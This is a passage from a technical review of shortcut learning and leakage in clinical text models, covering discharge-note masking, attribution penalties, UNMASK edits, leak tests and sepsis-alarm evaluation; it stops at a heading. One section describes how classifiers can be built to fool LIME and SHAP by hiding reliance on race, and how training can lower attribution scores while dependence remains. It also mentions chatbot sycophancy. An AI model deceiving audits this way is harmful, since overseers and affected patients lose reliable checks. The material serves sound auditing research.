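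The collapse may have had nothing to do with masking, because the discharge rates in the study's tables differ sharply before and after it. Before masking, 70 of the 313 patients (22%) left the next day. After masking, classifiers that never predicted discharge were right about 96% of the time, so only about 4% of those patients can have left. Masking words can't change how many patients went home, so the two sets of results must come from different patients or use different definitions of the outcome. When only 4% of patients leave, even a good model may give hardly anyone a probability of discharge above 0.5.

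The change also means the Brier scores cannot be compared directly. If a fraction p of patients leave, predicting p for everyone gives a Brier score of p(1 − p), which depends on p.

| | Before masking | After masking |
|---|---|---|
| Patients who left the next day | 22% | About 4% |
| Reported Brier score | 0.09 | 0.02 |
| Brier score from always predicting the base rate | 0.17 | 0.04 |

In both columns, the reported score is about half the score of a constant guess. The rarer outcome accounts for essentially all of the drop from 0.09 to 0.02, so the drop is little evidence of better calibration.

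The masked results give logistic regression a precision of 0.69 and a recall of 0.09, which is inconsistent with either set of patients. A precision of 0.69 requires at least 9 correct predictions out of 13. If those 9 discharges are only 9% of the total, there must have been at least 95 discharges. At a discharge rate of 4%, that would take more than 2,000 patients, but the study had 1,956.

It is also unclear what the SHAP step had left to remove. The fixed rules had already masked "discharge", "dispo", "dc", "next day", "overnight" and similar terms in the notes for the "before" models. The SHAP step could mask only words on the discharge list that those rules had missed. Masking a few more words seems unlikely to stop three different classifiers from making positive predictions when they also had 627 columns of structured data.

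The paper reports a final cohort of 1,251 patients, but that is the size of the training set alone. With the validation and test sets, the total is 1,956. These may all be reporting mistakes. Until the team explains them, the combined results can't show whether masking makes a model safer or more cautious.

### Comparisons that the discharge studies lack

Masking any words removes information and may make a model more cautious. To show that the choice of words matters, researchers need a second model trained on notes with the same number of randomly chosen words masked. Cho and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't include one.

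Madsen and colleagues compared masking the words each attribution method flags with masking random words. They scored each method by how much further it lowered performance. A score of zero means no extra drop, and 100% means that performance immediately falls to the level of a fully masked text. For detecting diabetes with RoBERTa, a close relative of BERT, plain gradients scored 58% and integrated gradients 26%. For classifying types of anaemia, they scored 18% and 12.5%. With an older type of network on the anaemia task, gradients scored 1%, which is indistinguishable from random masking. We therefore can't assume that masking high-scoring words in clinical notes lowers performance more than masking random words. Madsen and colleagues didn't test SHAP because they thought it would take too much computation to run on every text in every round.

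*Making Clinical Language Models Auditable* (Mu and Chen, 2026) makes a comparison closer to what an audit needs. Mu and Chen trained models to predict death within 30 days of leaving hospital from discharge notes in MIMIC-IV. They suppressed features inside the model and left the words in place. They found these features with a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites the model's internal numbers as a long list of features, only a few of which are active at any token. For each feature, a language model read the ten passages that activated it most strongly and described what they had in common. Mu and Chen ran this step three times and suppressed a feature only if every run classified it as an artefact of formatting or de-identification that is unrelated to mortality. To suppress a feature, they subtracted its contribution from the internal numbers, then trained the later layers on the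 result.

They remove every confirmed artefact, however weak, rather than choosing features by attribution score, because a weak artefact could still affect predictions in a hospital with different templates. This is the opposite of leaving listed words unmasked when their SHAP values are low. The subtraction remains part of the finished model, so the model works the same way during training and in use.

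As a check, Mu and Chen suppressed equal numbers of artefact features and mortality-related features. Suppressing artefacts improved performance, while suppressing mortality-related features reduced it, so the effect depends on which features are suppressed. But the test is easy to pass, because features related to death should help predict death. Randomly chosen features would have been a harder comparison.

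Mu and Chen also deleted the visible artefacts from the notes before training, which is closer to what Cho and colleagues do. AUROC rose from 0.832 to 0.855 in one of four set-ups and fell in the other three, by up to 0.019. The Brier score improved in two set-ups and got worse in two. Suppressing internal features gave better results in most cases. Mu and Chen trained each model only once.

Their Brier scores need the same caution as those from the discharge studies. Only 3.6% of the test patients died within 30 days, so always predicting the base rate would score 0.035. The best model with suppressed artefacts did worse, at 0.051. Mu and Chen gave extra weight to the rare deaths during training, which inflates the forecasts, so calibration may have improved partly because their method inflated them less. Their second dataset, MIMIC-III, comes from the same hospital, so they haven't tested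 whether the method protects a model when the templates change completely.

### What Cho and colleagues concede

The November paper lists several of these problems as limitations. Cho and colleagues note that the study lacked a random control, that another attribution method might select different words, and that the mask symbol could itself become predictive. The February paper adds that the word list is narrow and that the team didn't compute attributions for the combined classifiers. The team describes the November study as a focused demonstration and says that masking should complement prospective testing.

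They respond to the objection that some of the masked language may be legitimate planning by saying that they target only the most explicit phrases. But the most explicit phrase, "likely home tomorrow", may also be the most useful, because the surgeon has seen the patient. Whether to mask it depends on the model's purpose, which the hospital has to decide before anyone computes SHAP values.

Cho and colleagues report one result that bears more directly on reliance. After retraining, discharge words had much lower SHAP values, and descriptions of pain, mobility and recovery received more of the credit. The November paper cites its results table as numerical support, but that table contains only performance measures. Lower scores for the masked words would also be expected if the model had switched to synonyms.

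The results are consistent with the modest claim that masking the selected words changes how the model behaves. The November paper makes the stronger claim that the method "enforces temporal validity". Neither study supports this, because the surgeon's forecast can still be read from the rest of the sentence.

### An experiment that could settle the matter

A decisive experiment would use the same cut-off time for every patient, such as 6 p.m. on the day of surgery, and test every model on the same patients. Researchers would prepare several versions of the notes and train a model several times on each.

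| Training notes | What the version is for |
|---|---|
| Original notes | The starting point |
| Listed words with high SHAP values masked | The method of Cho and colleagues |
| Every word on the list masked | Shows whether SHAP adds anything to the list |
| Equally common random words masked | Shows whether the choice of words matters |
| Words that clinicians pick from the full SHAP ranking masked | Shows whether attribution can find cues that nobody listed |

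To check whether the mask symbol itself affects the results, the researchers would repeat the experiment with the test notes masked in the same way, and again with neutral words in place of the symbol. They would also recalibrate every model, including the original, before comparing Brier scores, because otherwise a model could score better just by predicting lower probabilities.

The researchers should mainly report how far the predicted probability moves when they add a discharge phrase, such as "home tomorrow", to a note or remove it. *UNMASK* uses edits of this kind to check whether a classifier depends on a pattern. The researchers should also test phrases they never masked, such as "daughter collecting in the morning", because a model that has switched to synonyms would still react to those.

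Patients whose surgeons wrongly predicted their discharge date would be especially informative. If a surgeon writes "likely home tomorrow" and the patient stays until Friday, a model that copies the forecast will make the same mistake, while one that has learned to assess recovery might avoid it. One hospital may have few such patients, so the researchers would probably need data from several.

If masking the words that SHAP flags reduced these mistakes more than masking random words did, that would be good evidence that SHAP-guided masking can prevent a shortcut. Hospitals could skip the probe if masking the whole list worked equally well.

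## Penalising attributions during training, and models whose attributions deceive

Instead of masking irrelevant words in the training notes, developers can leave them in place and penalise the model for using them. They add a penalty to the training loss, the quantity that training minimises, whenever an irrelevant word influences the output, as measured by its attribution score. The model then trains on notes that look like the ones it will read in use, with no mask symbol to learn from. Developers can also mark "tomorrow" as irrelevant in "home tomorrow" but not in "MRI tomorrow". However, because training now acts directly on the attribution scores, a word's score may fall even though the model still depends on that word.

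### Adding the gradient to the loss

Ross, Hughes and Doshi-Velez (2017), in *Right for the Right Reasons*, introduced the best-known version. Their loss is

L = Σ_n Σ_k −y_nk log(ŷ_nk) + λ_1 Σ_n Σ_d (A_nd × ∂/∂x_nd Σ_k log(ŷ_nk))² + λ_2 Σ_i θ_i².

Here n runs over the training examples, k over the classes and d over the input features. The label y_nk is 1 if example n belongs to class k and 0 otherwise, and ŷ_nk is the model's probability for that class. The first term is the usual loss, which is small when the model assigns high probability to the correct classes. In the second term, A_nd is 1 if someone has marked feature d as irrelevant for example n, and 0 otherwise. A_nd multiplies a gradient, which measures how fast the log probabilities change with the feature x_nd. The third term, often called weight decay, discourages large model weights θ_i. λ_1 and λ_2 set the strength of the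 two penalties.

In a simple example, a logistic regression has two inputs, one for "tomorrow" with a weight of 2 and one for "walking" with a weight of 1. Each input is 1 if the note contains the word and 0 if not. One patient's note contains both words, the model gives a 0.9 chance of discharge, and the patient goes home. The first term of the loss is −log 0.9, or about 0.105. With two classes and a prediction p, the gradient for a word is its weight times (1 − 2p), which is −1.6 for "tomorrow". If a developer has marked "tomorrow" and λ_1 is 0.04, the penalty is 0.04 × 1.6², or about 0.102. "Walking" adds nothing to the penalty because it is unmarked.

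Now suppose training swaps the two weights. The prediction is still 0.9 and the squared weights have the same sum, but the penalty drops to 0.04 × 0.8², or about 0.026. Both models fit the note equally well, so the one that relies more on "walking" now has the lower loss. But when the prediction is exactly 0.5, the factor 1 − 2p is zero, so the note adds no penalty no matter how heavily the model relies on "tomorrow".

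Developers usually choose settings such as λ_1 by accuracy on held-out data, but that fails here because held-out notes from the same hospital contain the same shortcut. Ross and colleagues recommend raising λ_1 until the first two terms are about equal, as in the example. If λ_1 is far too high, the model does no better than guessing.

The researchers tested the penalty on handwritten digits with a grey square in one corner. In the training images the shade of the square matched the digit, and in the test images it was random. An ordinary network scored 55% on the test. When the researchers marked the squares as irrelevant, accuracy rose to about 96%, the same as for a network trained on normal digits. They used their text data, the newsgroup messages about atheism and Christianity, only to compare explanations and look for alternative models, so the paper doesn't show that the penalty can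 remove a known shortcut from text.

The penalty requires someone to specify which inputs are irrelevant. When nobody knows, Ross and colleagues suggest training a model, marking the inputs with the largest gradients, training a second model that avoids them, and repeating. An expert can then choose among models that rely on different inputs. On the digits, the network stopped relying on the grey squares after one round, though in some cases a later model used them again. The method could help an auditor discover an unsuspected cue, if the expert recognises it as a fault.

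In 2020, Rieger and colleagues replaced the gradient with contextual decomposition, which follows a chosen group of inputs through the network and estimates how much of the output comes from that group. They applied it to skin photographs in which about half of the harmless lesions had a colourful patch beside them.

### Why the gradient at one point is not enough

A gradient measures only how the prediction responds to tiny changes in the input. Suppose a model predicts 0.9 when a marked feature is above 0.5 and 0.2 when it is below 0.5. If the feature is always 0 or 1 in the training data, the gradient is zero at both values, so the penalty is also zero. But switching the feature from 1 to 0 still lowers the prediction by 0.7.

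In *Use Perturbations when Learning from Explanations* (2023), Heo and colleagues illustrate the problem using an example with two inputs, one of them irrelevant. The penalty made the class boundary insensitive to the irrelevant input at every training point, but the boundary still varied with that input between those points. They argue that the penalty works reliably only if something else, such as strong weight decay, keeps the model smooth, and this smoothing can make the model worse at its real task.

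Ghitu, Wicker and Piratla (2025), in *Model Guidance via Robust Feature Attribution*, start from the same diagnosis. They point out that even in small networks, a slight change to the irrelevant features can alter the gradient drastically. Their method, R4, uses the loss

L = ℓ(f(x), y) + λ max ‖m ⊙ ∇f(x + m ⊙ ξ)‖, taken over all ξ with ‖ξ‖ < ε.

The first term is again the ordinary loss. The mask m marks the irrelevant features, as A does above, and ⊙ multiplies two lists number by number. The loss penalises the largest gradient that appears when the marked features change by up to ε. If that gradient is δ, changes of up to ε in the marked features can't move the output by more than δ × ε. In the example with the sudden jump, the largest gradient would be very steep as soon as ε was large enough to reach the jump.

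Finding the true maximum takes too much computation for a complex network, so Ghitu and colleagues use three approximations. Rand-R4 tries random changes and keeps the worst. Adv-R4 searches for a bad change step by step. Cert-R4 calculates a limit that no change can exceed, which is safer but always too pessimistic. As printed, the general formulas for all three measure how far the gradient moves from its value at the original input, rather than how large it is. They would therefore not penalise a linear model that relied entirely on the shortcut, because its gradient is the same everywhere. The version for text penalises the gradient itself.

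Only one of the paper's six datasets is text. The researchers put "spielberg" at the start of every positive film review in the training data and "jonah" at the start of every negative one. Each test review contained one of the two words, chosen at random. The table shows the results for BERT. Worst-group accuracy is the accuracy on the group of reviews where the model does worst, and the last column shows how much that accuracy varied between training runs.

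| Training | Average accuracy | Worst-group accuracy | Standard deviation of worst group |
|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 50.0% | 0.1% | 0.0 |
| Gradient penalty at one point | 71.4% | 64.7% | 19.7 |
| Rand-R4 | 78.2% | 74.0% | 5.4 |
| Adv-R4 | 86.8% | 83.0% | 12.3 |

Without a penalty, the model followed the planted word almost completely. Even the simple gradient penalty helped a lot, but worst-group accuracy varied so much with it that one successful training run would be weak evidence that the next would succeed. The pattern was similar on the skin photographs with coloured patches, where worst-group accuracy was 52% without a penalty, 63% with the simple penalty and 78% with Rand-R4.

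In the text version, R4 replaces marked words with other words from a list of known spurious words and penalises the resulting gradients. Like masking and retraining, it therefore protects only against words on the list.

People or software must also mark where the irrelevant features are. Ghitu and colleagues report that marking 20% of the training examples can be enough. When they deliberately introduced errors into the marks on images, marks that were too large did the most damage, because training then suppressed relevant features too, while marks that were too small did little harm. For a clinical note, this suggests marking "likely home tomorrow" but not "if pain controlled".

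In one side experiment, the team left weight decay at its usual strength, and the accuracy of every method that used weight decay hardly changed with the share of marked examples. Some of the benefit that researchers credit to human annotation may therefore come from making the model smoother in general.

### Penalising a concept inside the model

Some shortcuts, such as a slightly brighter X-ray, have no location, so nobody can draw a mask around them. In *Ensuring Medical AI Safety*, Pahde, Wiegand and colleagues (2025) compare a model's activations for images with and without such an artefact to find a direction h that represents it. One of the methods they test then adds the penalty (∇_a f · h)², where f is the model's output and a is its activations. The penalty is high if the output changes when a moves along h.

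This method needs only a yes-or-no label for each image, and the team also reduces the labelling work. Software groups images by their attribution patterns and shows the unusual groups to developers and clinicians, who decide whether each group reflects an artefact or a rare but valid sign. The confirmed examples give a first estimate of the direction h. The software then ranks the remaining images by how strongly they align with h, and people check the top of the list. In skin photographs and chest X-rays, this process found rulers and pacemakers that the existing labels had missed.

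Searching for unusual groups can miss a shortcut that the model uses often. Pahde and colleagues added static noise to half of the heart recordings with one diagnosis. The affected recordings formed a group, but not an unusual one, because the model used the noise so often. A phrase found in most of a hospital's discharge notes could be missed in the same way. The study covers skin photographs, endoscopy images, chest X-rays and heart recordings, but no text.

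*Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* (Fel, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) applies similar penalties to chest X-ray models. In the training data, every patient with a collapsed lung had a chest drain and nobody else did. Drains treat collapsed lungs, so a model that detects drains resembles one that predicts sepsis from antibiotics. Worst-group accuracy was 33% without a penalty and 56% for a model trained on balanced data. Several penalties matched or exceeded that 56%.

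The team had a language model, rather than a radiologist, judge which of the image model's internal features looked spurious. It picked out drains, as well as electrode leads, text markers and image borders. This is a promising way to find cues that nobody has listed, but it still relied on drain labels. The researchers used the language model's choices to sort a pool of images they had already balanced by drain status, and they chose the final settings by worst-group accuracy, which also requires drain labels. Each group had 25 test patients, so one patient changes a group's accuracy by four percentage points.

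The paper also tests attribution penalties on text. Chatbots can become sycophantic during training, meaning here that they abandon an answer when the user objects. A penalty based on gradient times input reduced this behaviour in models with 7 to 32 billion parameters while preserving general abilities, but several other attribution penalties did not help. None of these studies applied an attribution penalty to a model that reads clinical notes.

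### Explanations designed to mislead

After training with a penalty, a developer could recompute the attribution scores to check whether the flagged words now score low. But a low score is weak evidence that the model has stopped using those words, as researchers have shown by deliberately deceiving attribution methods.

LIME and SHAP rely on altered copies of an input, which often look unlike real data. Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2019), in *Fooling LIME and SHAP*, built classifiers that exploit this difference. Each classifier decides purely by race or gender when an input resembles a real record, but uses a harmless feature when it resembles an altered copy. The scores come mostly from the altered copies, so they reflect the harmless feature. The team tested this on data about 6,172 criminal defendants, 1,994 US communities and 1,000 German loan applicants, and reports that LIME and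 SHAP did not flag race or gender as important. The data were tables rather than text, but a note with a third of its words missing is also easy to tell from a real one.

A plain gradient uses no altered copies, so this trick would not work on it. But a large network can give nearly the same answers with many different weights, and someone can train it further to find weights that produce a chosen explanation. Both Anders et al. and Heo et al. (2019) changed models' explanations this way. The survey *SoK* (2023) reports that such fine-tuning can manipulate feature-importance scores with little effect on accuracy. *Explainability for fair machine learning* (2020) cites a similar result by Dimanov et al., who suppressed the apparent importance of a protected attribute, such as sex or race, without substantially changing the model's output.

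In all these cases, somebody deliberately produced a misleading explanation. That is a concern for a hospital buying a model from a company with something to hide. But a penalty added in good faith also rewards low attribution scores, so a hospital that trains its own model might get low scores without removing the model's dependence on the penalised features. Fel and colleagues call this "circumvention". They avoid terms that suggest an intent to conceal, since training only adjusts the model to reduce the loss.

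### When the score falls but the dependence remains

The best evidence from text is in Ferreira, Titov and Aziz (2024), *Explanation Regularisation through the Lens of Attributions*. They trained a relative of BERT to judge the tone of sentences from film reviews, and penalised it whenever its attribution scores did not match the words that people had marked as reasons for the verdict. They then scored the same models with attribution methods they had not used in training.

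The table shows how well three methods agreed with the human marks, on a scale where 50 is chance and 100 is perfect. Top-layer attention uses only the last layer's attention weights. Attention rollout combines the attention weights of all layers, and DecompX traces each token's contribution through the whole network. The last column gives the F1 score on longer film reviews from another source.

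| Training | Top-layer attention | Attention rollout | DecompX | F1 on other reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 35.6 | 27.9 | 57.5 | 91.0 |
| Penalty on top-layer attention | 78.6 | 27.9 | 57.8 | 93.1 |
| Strict penalty on attention rollout | 63.2 | 89.1 | 81.3 | 89.6 |

The penalty on top-layer attention more than doubled the agreement for that method but did not change it for the other two. Ferreira and colleagues found that the attention weights changed only in the top layer. The model did slightly better on reviews from other sources, mainly because fewer training runs went badly, but there was little sign that it relied more on the marked words.

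The other attribution methods' results changed only when the researchers forced the penalty close to its lowest possible value and applied it to a method that covers every layer. F1 then fell from 94.4 to 91.1 on test sentences from the original source, and it also fell on the longer reviews. A penalty can therefore improve the score it targets without changing much else. The study is less direct evidence about shortcuts because the researchers planted no cue and judged the models' reliance by other attribution methods, which can also be wrong.

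Fel and colleagues also measured behaviour. They trained an image model to tell land birds from water birds on photographs where the background always matched the type of bird. Worst-group accuracy was 52% without a penalty. Penalising one fixed direction that represented the background raised it to about 85%, but the background information gradually shifted to a direction that the penalty did not cover. Recalculating the direction every 50 training steps raised accuracy to 95%, so the fixed penalty had evidently removed much of the model's dependence on the background but not all of it.

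The choice of which direction to penalise also affects accuracy. In a test with a fixed image encoder, penalising the average difference between land and water backgrounds gave a worst-group accuracy of about 90%, while penalising the direction that a standard classifier used to detect the background gave about 80%. Pahde and colleagues likewise advise using different directions to detect a cue and to remove it. A direction that detects discharge phrases well may therefore be a poor one to penalise.

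Pahde and colleagues' study of skin photographs also shows a gap between a model's score and its behaviour. One method in the study subtracts the artefact's direction from the model's internal numbers whenever it detects the artefact, in this case a black circle like the edge of a microscope image. After this correction, the model's sensitivity to the circle measured 0.07 on a scale from 0 (none) to 0.5, yet its accuracy fell from 87% on images without the circle to 60% when the researchers inserted it. The circle may have hidden part of some images, but a score of 0.07 gave little reason to expect a 27-point drop.

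### What removing a spurious feature can cost

Even if a penalty or a mask works as intended, the new model may be worse. Khani and Liang (2020), in *Removing Spurious Features can Hurt Accuracy and Affect Groups Disproportionately*, analysed this for noiseless linear regression where the model has more weights than the training data can determine. Many sets of weights then fit the data perfectly, and researchers usually assume that training settles on the set with the smallest weights. Removing a feature changes which set that is.

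For example, suppose a recovery score equals 2a + 2b + 2c, where a, b and c are three measurements, and a spurious feature s happens to equal a + b − c. The only training patient has a = 1 and b = c = 0, so the score is 2 and s is 1. Without s, the smallest weights that fit are 2 for a and 0 for the rest. With s, they are 1 for a and 1 for s. The two models agree on the training patient but not on new ones:

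| New patient | True score | Prediction with s | Prediction without s |
|---|---|---|---|
| b = 1, a and c = 0 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| c = 1, a and b = 0 | 2 | −1 | 0 |

Removing s raises the error from 1 to 2 for patients like the first, where s made up for something the model had not learned from the training data, and lowers it from 3 to 2 for patients like the second, where s was misleading. Overall accuracy can therefore go up or down depending on how many patients are of each kind. If the training patients had varied independently in all three measurements, the models with and without s would both predict perfectly.

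Khani and Liang show that the loss can occur even in balanced data, where each outcome appears equally often with each value of the spurious feature. Removing one spurious feature can also make a model more sensitive to others, a risk that Ghitu and colleagues acknowledge for their own method. Khani and Liang's proofs cover only the linear case, but their experiments with more complex models on toxic comments and photographs of faces gave consistent results. A hospital that suppresses discharge phrases should therefore compare errors before and after the change separately for different groups of patients, such as those with short notes or unusual operations.

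Khani and Liang also show that a robust form of self-training, in which a model learns from an earlier model's answers on unlabelled examples, can remove a spurious feature without lowering overall accuracy. This remedy may not suit a discharge model meant to give surgeons a second opinion, because the earlier model's answers would already reflect the surgeons' forecasts. The new model could learn to reproduce those forecasts from other words in the notes.

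## Tests that change the input instead of explaining the output

Training with a penalty can lower a word's attribution score while the model goes on depending on the word. To find out whether the dependence is gone, researchers can change the word and run the model again. If x is the original note and x′ the edited one, they measure

effect = f(x′) − f(x).

An attribution score divides one prediction among the words of a note, and the result depends on the method and the baseline. The effect of an edit is how far the output moves when the note changes, so it doesn't require dividing the prediction among words. However, it applies only to the edit tested. In the earlier example of a note with seven discharge phrases, deleting one phrase changes nothing, but deleting all seven lowers the prediction by 0.70. A large effect also doesn't prove that the model is faulty, since deleting "walking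 unaided" should lower a sound model's prediction too.

### UNMASK: from candidate patterns to tested ones

Testing a model by editing its input usually requires someone to think of the edits. Ravuru and Srivastava designed *UNMASK* (2026) to suggest them automatically. Their main test used a classifier that reads two sentences and decides whether the second follows from the first (entailment), contradicts it, or does neither (neutral).

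GPT-4o first read 5,000 training examples in small batches, without their labels, and proposed superficial patterns. It wrote each one as a rule that a computer can run, such as "the second sentence has more than 1.5 times as many words as the first". This produced 625 candidate rules. A second language model checked them, GPT-4o rewrote the faulty ones, and software merged near-duplicates, leaving 172.

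Statistical tests then narrow the list. Software applies every rule to the examples and uses 70% of them to test whether each pattern is associated with a label, correcting for the large number of tests. The association must appear again in the other 30%. Ten patterns remained after further filtering and ranking. These patterns are shortcuts that a model could learn, but the process so far has examined only the data, so it doesn't show whether any model learned them.

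The next step uses examples that contain the pattern but have a different correct label from the one it usually accompanies. If the classifier wrongly assigns the usual label more often to these examples than to examples without the pattern, the pattern advances to the final test. All ten patterns advanced to that test for both BERT and RoBERTa.

In the final test, GPT-4o edits each example to remove the pattern while keeping the correct answer the same. The rule confirms that the pattern is gone, and the second language model checks that the correct answer hasn't changed. *UNMASK* counts a pattern as used if the edits lower the classifier's probability for the associated label by more than 3 percentage points on average and the drop is statistically significant.

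This confirmed nine of the ten patterns for BERT and six for RoBERTa, and the results were the same in three training runs. The table shows five of the patterns. The odds ratio measures how strongly a pattern is associated with its label in the data, and the changes in probability appear to be for BERT.

| Pattern | Odds ratio | Change in probability (points) | BERT uses it | RoBERTa uses it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
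| The sentences share more than two words | 3.49 | −15.0 | Yes | Yes |
| The second sentence is over 1.5 times as long | 3.26 | −11.1 | Yes | Yes |
| The second sentence contains a negation | 2.86 | −7.9 | Yes | Yes |
| "There", "is", "are" or "was" in the first, "no" or "none" in the second | 5.39 | −6.8 | Yes | No |
| "Always", "all" or "every" in the first, "never", "none" or "no" in the second | 10.01 | −7.4 | No | No |

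Highlighted words can't reveal two of these patterns, shared words and relative length. Retraining BERT with the confirmed rules raised its accuracy from about 52% to 65% on a test set designed so that the shared-words shortcut fails.

The last row is weak evidence for the researchers' claim that a model may ignore even a strong association, although the claim is true in general. The average drop of 7.4 points is almost as large as the drop for negations. It missed statistical significance because there were only 27 usable pairs, and the researchers estimate that a test this small would detect an effect of this size only about a third of the time. An auditor testing a phrase that occurs in a few dozen notes would have the same problem, and should call such a result inconclusive rather than conclude that the model ignores the phrase.

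On film reviews, *UNMASK* found sentiment words strongly associated with the verdict but confirmed none of the five in one dataset or the eight in another. The researchers expected this because the task is about sentiment. But the edits had to preserve the verdict, so GPT-4o presumably replaced "terrible" with other negative wording, which a sound model would treat the same way.

The same procedure could mislead an auditor of discharge notes. If the edit changes "home tomorrow" to "leaves in the morning", a model that copies surgeons' forecasts will give the same prediction, and it will seem that the model doesn't use the phrase. The edit has to remove every wording of the forecast from the note.

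Edits can also go wrong. A reviewer who checked 100 accepted edits found that 94 preserved the correct answer and 98 removed the pattern. Even a good edit changes other properties of the text, and *UNMASK* often removes several patterns at once, so the measured effect is an upper limit for each pattern. *UNMASK* also can't find patterns that can't be written as rules, such as writing style.

All of its data were general: sentence pairs, online comments, film reviews and ratings of chatbot answers. On clinical notes, many of the surviving patterns would reflect ordinary medicine, and a clinician would have to separate these from the shortcuts. Trying the method would be cheap, because one full run on the sentence pairs cost less than ten dollars.

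### Changing one word about the patient

A much simpler edit is to change the patient's stated gender. In *Trajectory-Guided Steering*, Sakib, Zhu and Uzuner (2026) asked Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, whether hospital discharge summaries showed that the patient had each of 16 diseases. They asked every question twice, once describing the patient as male and once as female. They considered gender irrelevant to these diagnoses, so the answer should have stayed the same. It changed for an average of 25.1% of summaries across the 16 diseases, including 9.7% for gout and 53.5% for hypertension.

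The researchers swapped the word in the question but left the summary unchanged, so in one of the two versions the summary could use "she" throughout while the question described the patient as male. Some answers may have changed because of this contradiction rather than because the model associates a disease with one gender. The wording of the question also mattered, since a paraphrase reduced the average to 21.2%. To measure how much of the effect is due to gender, the researchers would need to compare it with the effect of a neutral edit, such as a different ward name, because a model that is nearly undecided between yes and no may change its answer after almost any edit.

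The paper's main contribution is a correction that requires no retraining. It measures the model's preference for "yes" or "no" at each layer. If an early layer and the last layer favor the same answer and the preference has grown, the correction pushes the output further toward that answer. If both favor "yes" but the preference has hardly grown, it pushes the output toward "no". Otherwise it doesn't change the output.

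The correction reduced the share of answers that changed with the gender word from 53.5% to 38.0% for hypertension and from 25.1% to 21.5% overall, though the share rose for two diseases. It fixed 17.7% of the model's wrong answers and made 1.3% of the right ones wrong.

Sakib and colleagues also removed mentions of alcohol and smoking from patients' social history notes and asked about drug use. This changed 31.7% of answers before the correction and 16.8% after it. The correction can be applied without knowing which feature causes the errors. That makes it convenient, but it also means a hospital can't use it to find out what was wrong.

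### Looking for leaks

To test for a leak, researchers can remove the suspected information, give a model only that information, or recreate the conditions in which the model would run.

The first approach, masking ablation, compares a model's performance with and without the suspected words. In *Note2Narr*, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026) used a language model to turn university counsellors' records of 224 students into 981 synthetic counselling dialogues. They trained classifiers to predict the students' mental health diagnoses from these dialogues. When they masked disease names, severity terms and diagnostic phrases, the area under the precision–recall curve changed by at most 0.005. They concluded that the classifiers did not rely solely on explicit diagnostic wording.

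That conclusion is fair, but the label could still have leaked. The system that wrote the dialogues had each student's diagnosis, and one of its components checked every exchange for consistency with it. Any sentence might therefore reveal the diagnosis, even one that doesn't name a disease. Chen and colleagues also shuffled the diagnoses among the training students 200 times, and the average AUROC fell from 0.739 to 0.509. This shows that the classifiers had learned a real link between text and label, but shuffling would break that link whether it came from a leak or a genuine symptom.

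The second approach is to train a model without the text of the notes, using only their number, length, type, author and time of day. Beaulieu-Jones and colleagues applied this idea when they used hospital charges, without any test results, to predict deaths. If such a model performs almost as well as the full one, the hospital has little evidence that the full model benefits from the medical content. The test is quick and can reveal leaks that highlighted words would not show, such as a period of note collection that depends on the discharge date. However, it shows only that the information is available, and the full model may not use it.

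Time replay, the third approach, uses the times when staff stored each item to rebuild the record as the system would have shown it at prediction time. *TWICE* (2026), which presents a model of intensive care patients, reports that 10.15% of notes had an official time earlier than when they were created. Moving every note to the time when staff filed its first version barely changed the average AUROC of a simpler comparison model, from 0.8444 to 0.8434 over 44 prediction tasks. But that model received only the type of each note, not its text, so replay could matter much more for a model that reads the notes. Replay also requires old versions of notes. If a surgeon amends Monday's note on Wednesday, the final text is the wrong input for a Monday forecast, so Yang and colleagues advise preserving each version.

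### Later years and other hospitals

A shortcut based on local habits may stop working when those habits change, so researchers also test models on later patients and in other hospitals. In *Variable-aware representation, not relation typing, explains the performance of an event-graph model*, Uddin, Bhuiyan and Orpita (2026) trained a model to predict death in hospital from the first 48 hours of intensive care. The training data came from patients treated at a Boston hospital from 2008 to 2016, and the model was tested on later patients there and on 54,696 stays in 205 other hospitals. AUROC was 0.896 for the Boston patients of 2020–2022 and 0.809 at the other hospitals. The drop could come from a shortcut, different patients or different ways of measuring them.

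An earlier version of the model had a leak that this design might well have missed. Its inputs included the total length of the intensive care stay, which nobody knows until the stay ends. Uddin and colleagues found the leak by auditing the inputs. Longer stays were associated with death, and other hospitals also record length of stay, so the leak could have improved the model's results there too.

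In a silent trial, the model runs on live data at the hospital that wants to use it, but staff don't see its predictions. Because the data is live, the model can't receive notes written after the prediction or a time window chosen using the discharge date. Yang and colleagues recommend such trials because they also expose delays and missing data in the hospital's systems. The main drawback is the time they take. If 22% of patients go home the next day, a hospital needs about 450 operations to observe 100 such discharges. A silent trial also won't expose a model that copies surgeons' forecasts, because surgeons will keep writing them during the trial.

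### Scoring a sepsis alarm before treatment begins

Researchers can test whether a model adds to what clinicians already know by discarding the predictions it makes after clinicians have acted. *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment* (Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues, 2024) did this for the early version of Epic's sepsis alarm, using 77,582 hospital stays at the University of Michigan, 3,766 of them with sepsis. The alarm calculates a score every 20 minutes, and the researchers took the highest score before a cutoff as the prediction for the whole stay. They counted antibiotics, intravenous fluids, blood cultures and lactate tests as signs of treatment.

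| Scores included | AUROC | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| All, up to discharge | 0.87 | 16% | 79% |
| Before the patient met the sepsis criteria | 0.62 | 8% | 38% |
| Also before the first sign of treatment | 0.47 | 5% | 20% |

The first sign of treatment came before the sepsis criteria in 84.8% of the stays with sepsis. An evaluation that stops at the criteria therefore credits the alarm for many patients whom doctors were already investigating or treating. AUROC also depended on which sign was used as the cutoff. It was 0.53 for scores before a blood culture and 0.61 for scores before fluids.

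Copying clinicians explains only part of the drop from 0.62 to 0.47. An earlier cutoff also leaves less information, with a median of 22 orders in the record instead of 79. Kamran and colleagues built a comparison model that used vital signs, nursing scores, demographics and past visits but no clinicians' orders. Its AUROC fell from 0.60 to 0.51, a drop more than half as large as the first model's.

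Using the highest score from each stay may also have made the alarm look worse. Half the patients with sepsis met the criteria within about five hours of admission, which is time for about 15 scores. The median stay without sepsis was 86 hours, time for nearly 260. If patients without sepsis were scored for most of their stay, they had many more chances to get a high score, which could help explain an AUROC below 0.5. Comparing patients at the same number of hours after admission would avoid the problem.

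The result also applies only to that version. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (2026) reports a test of the second version on 227,091 hospital stays in four US health systems. The AUROC fell only slightly with a similar restriction. Performance still varied considerably between institutions and many alarms were false, so the researchers advise hospitals to test the model locally.

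### A worked audit of a discharge model

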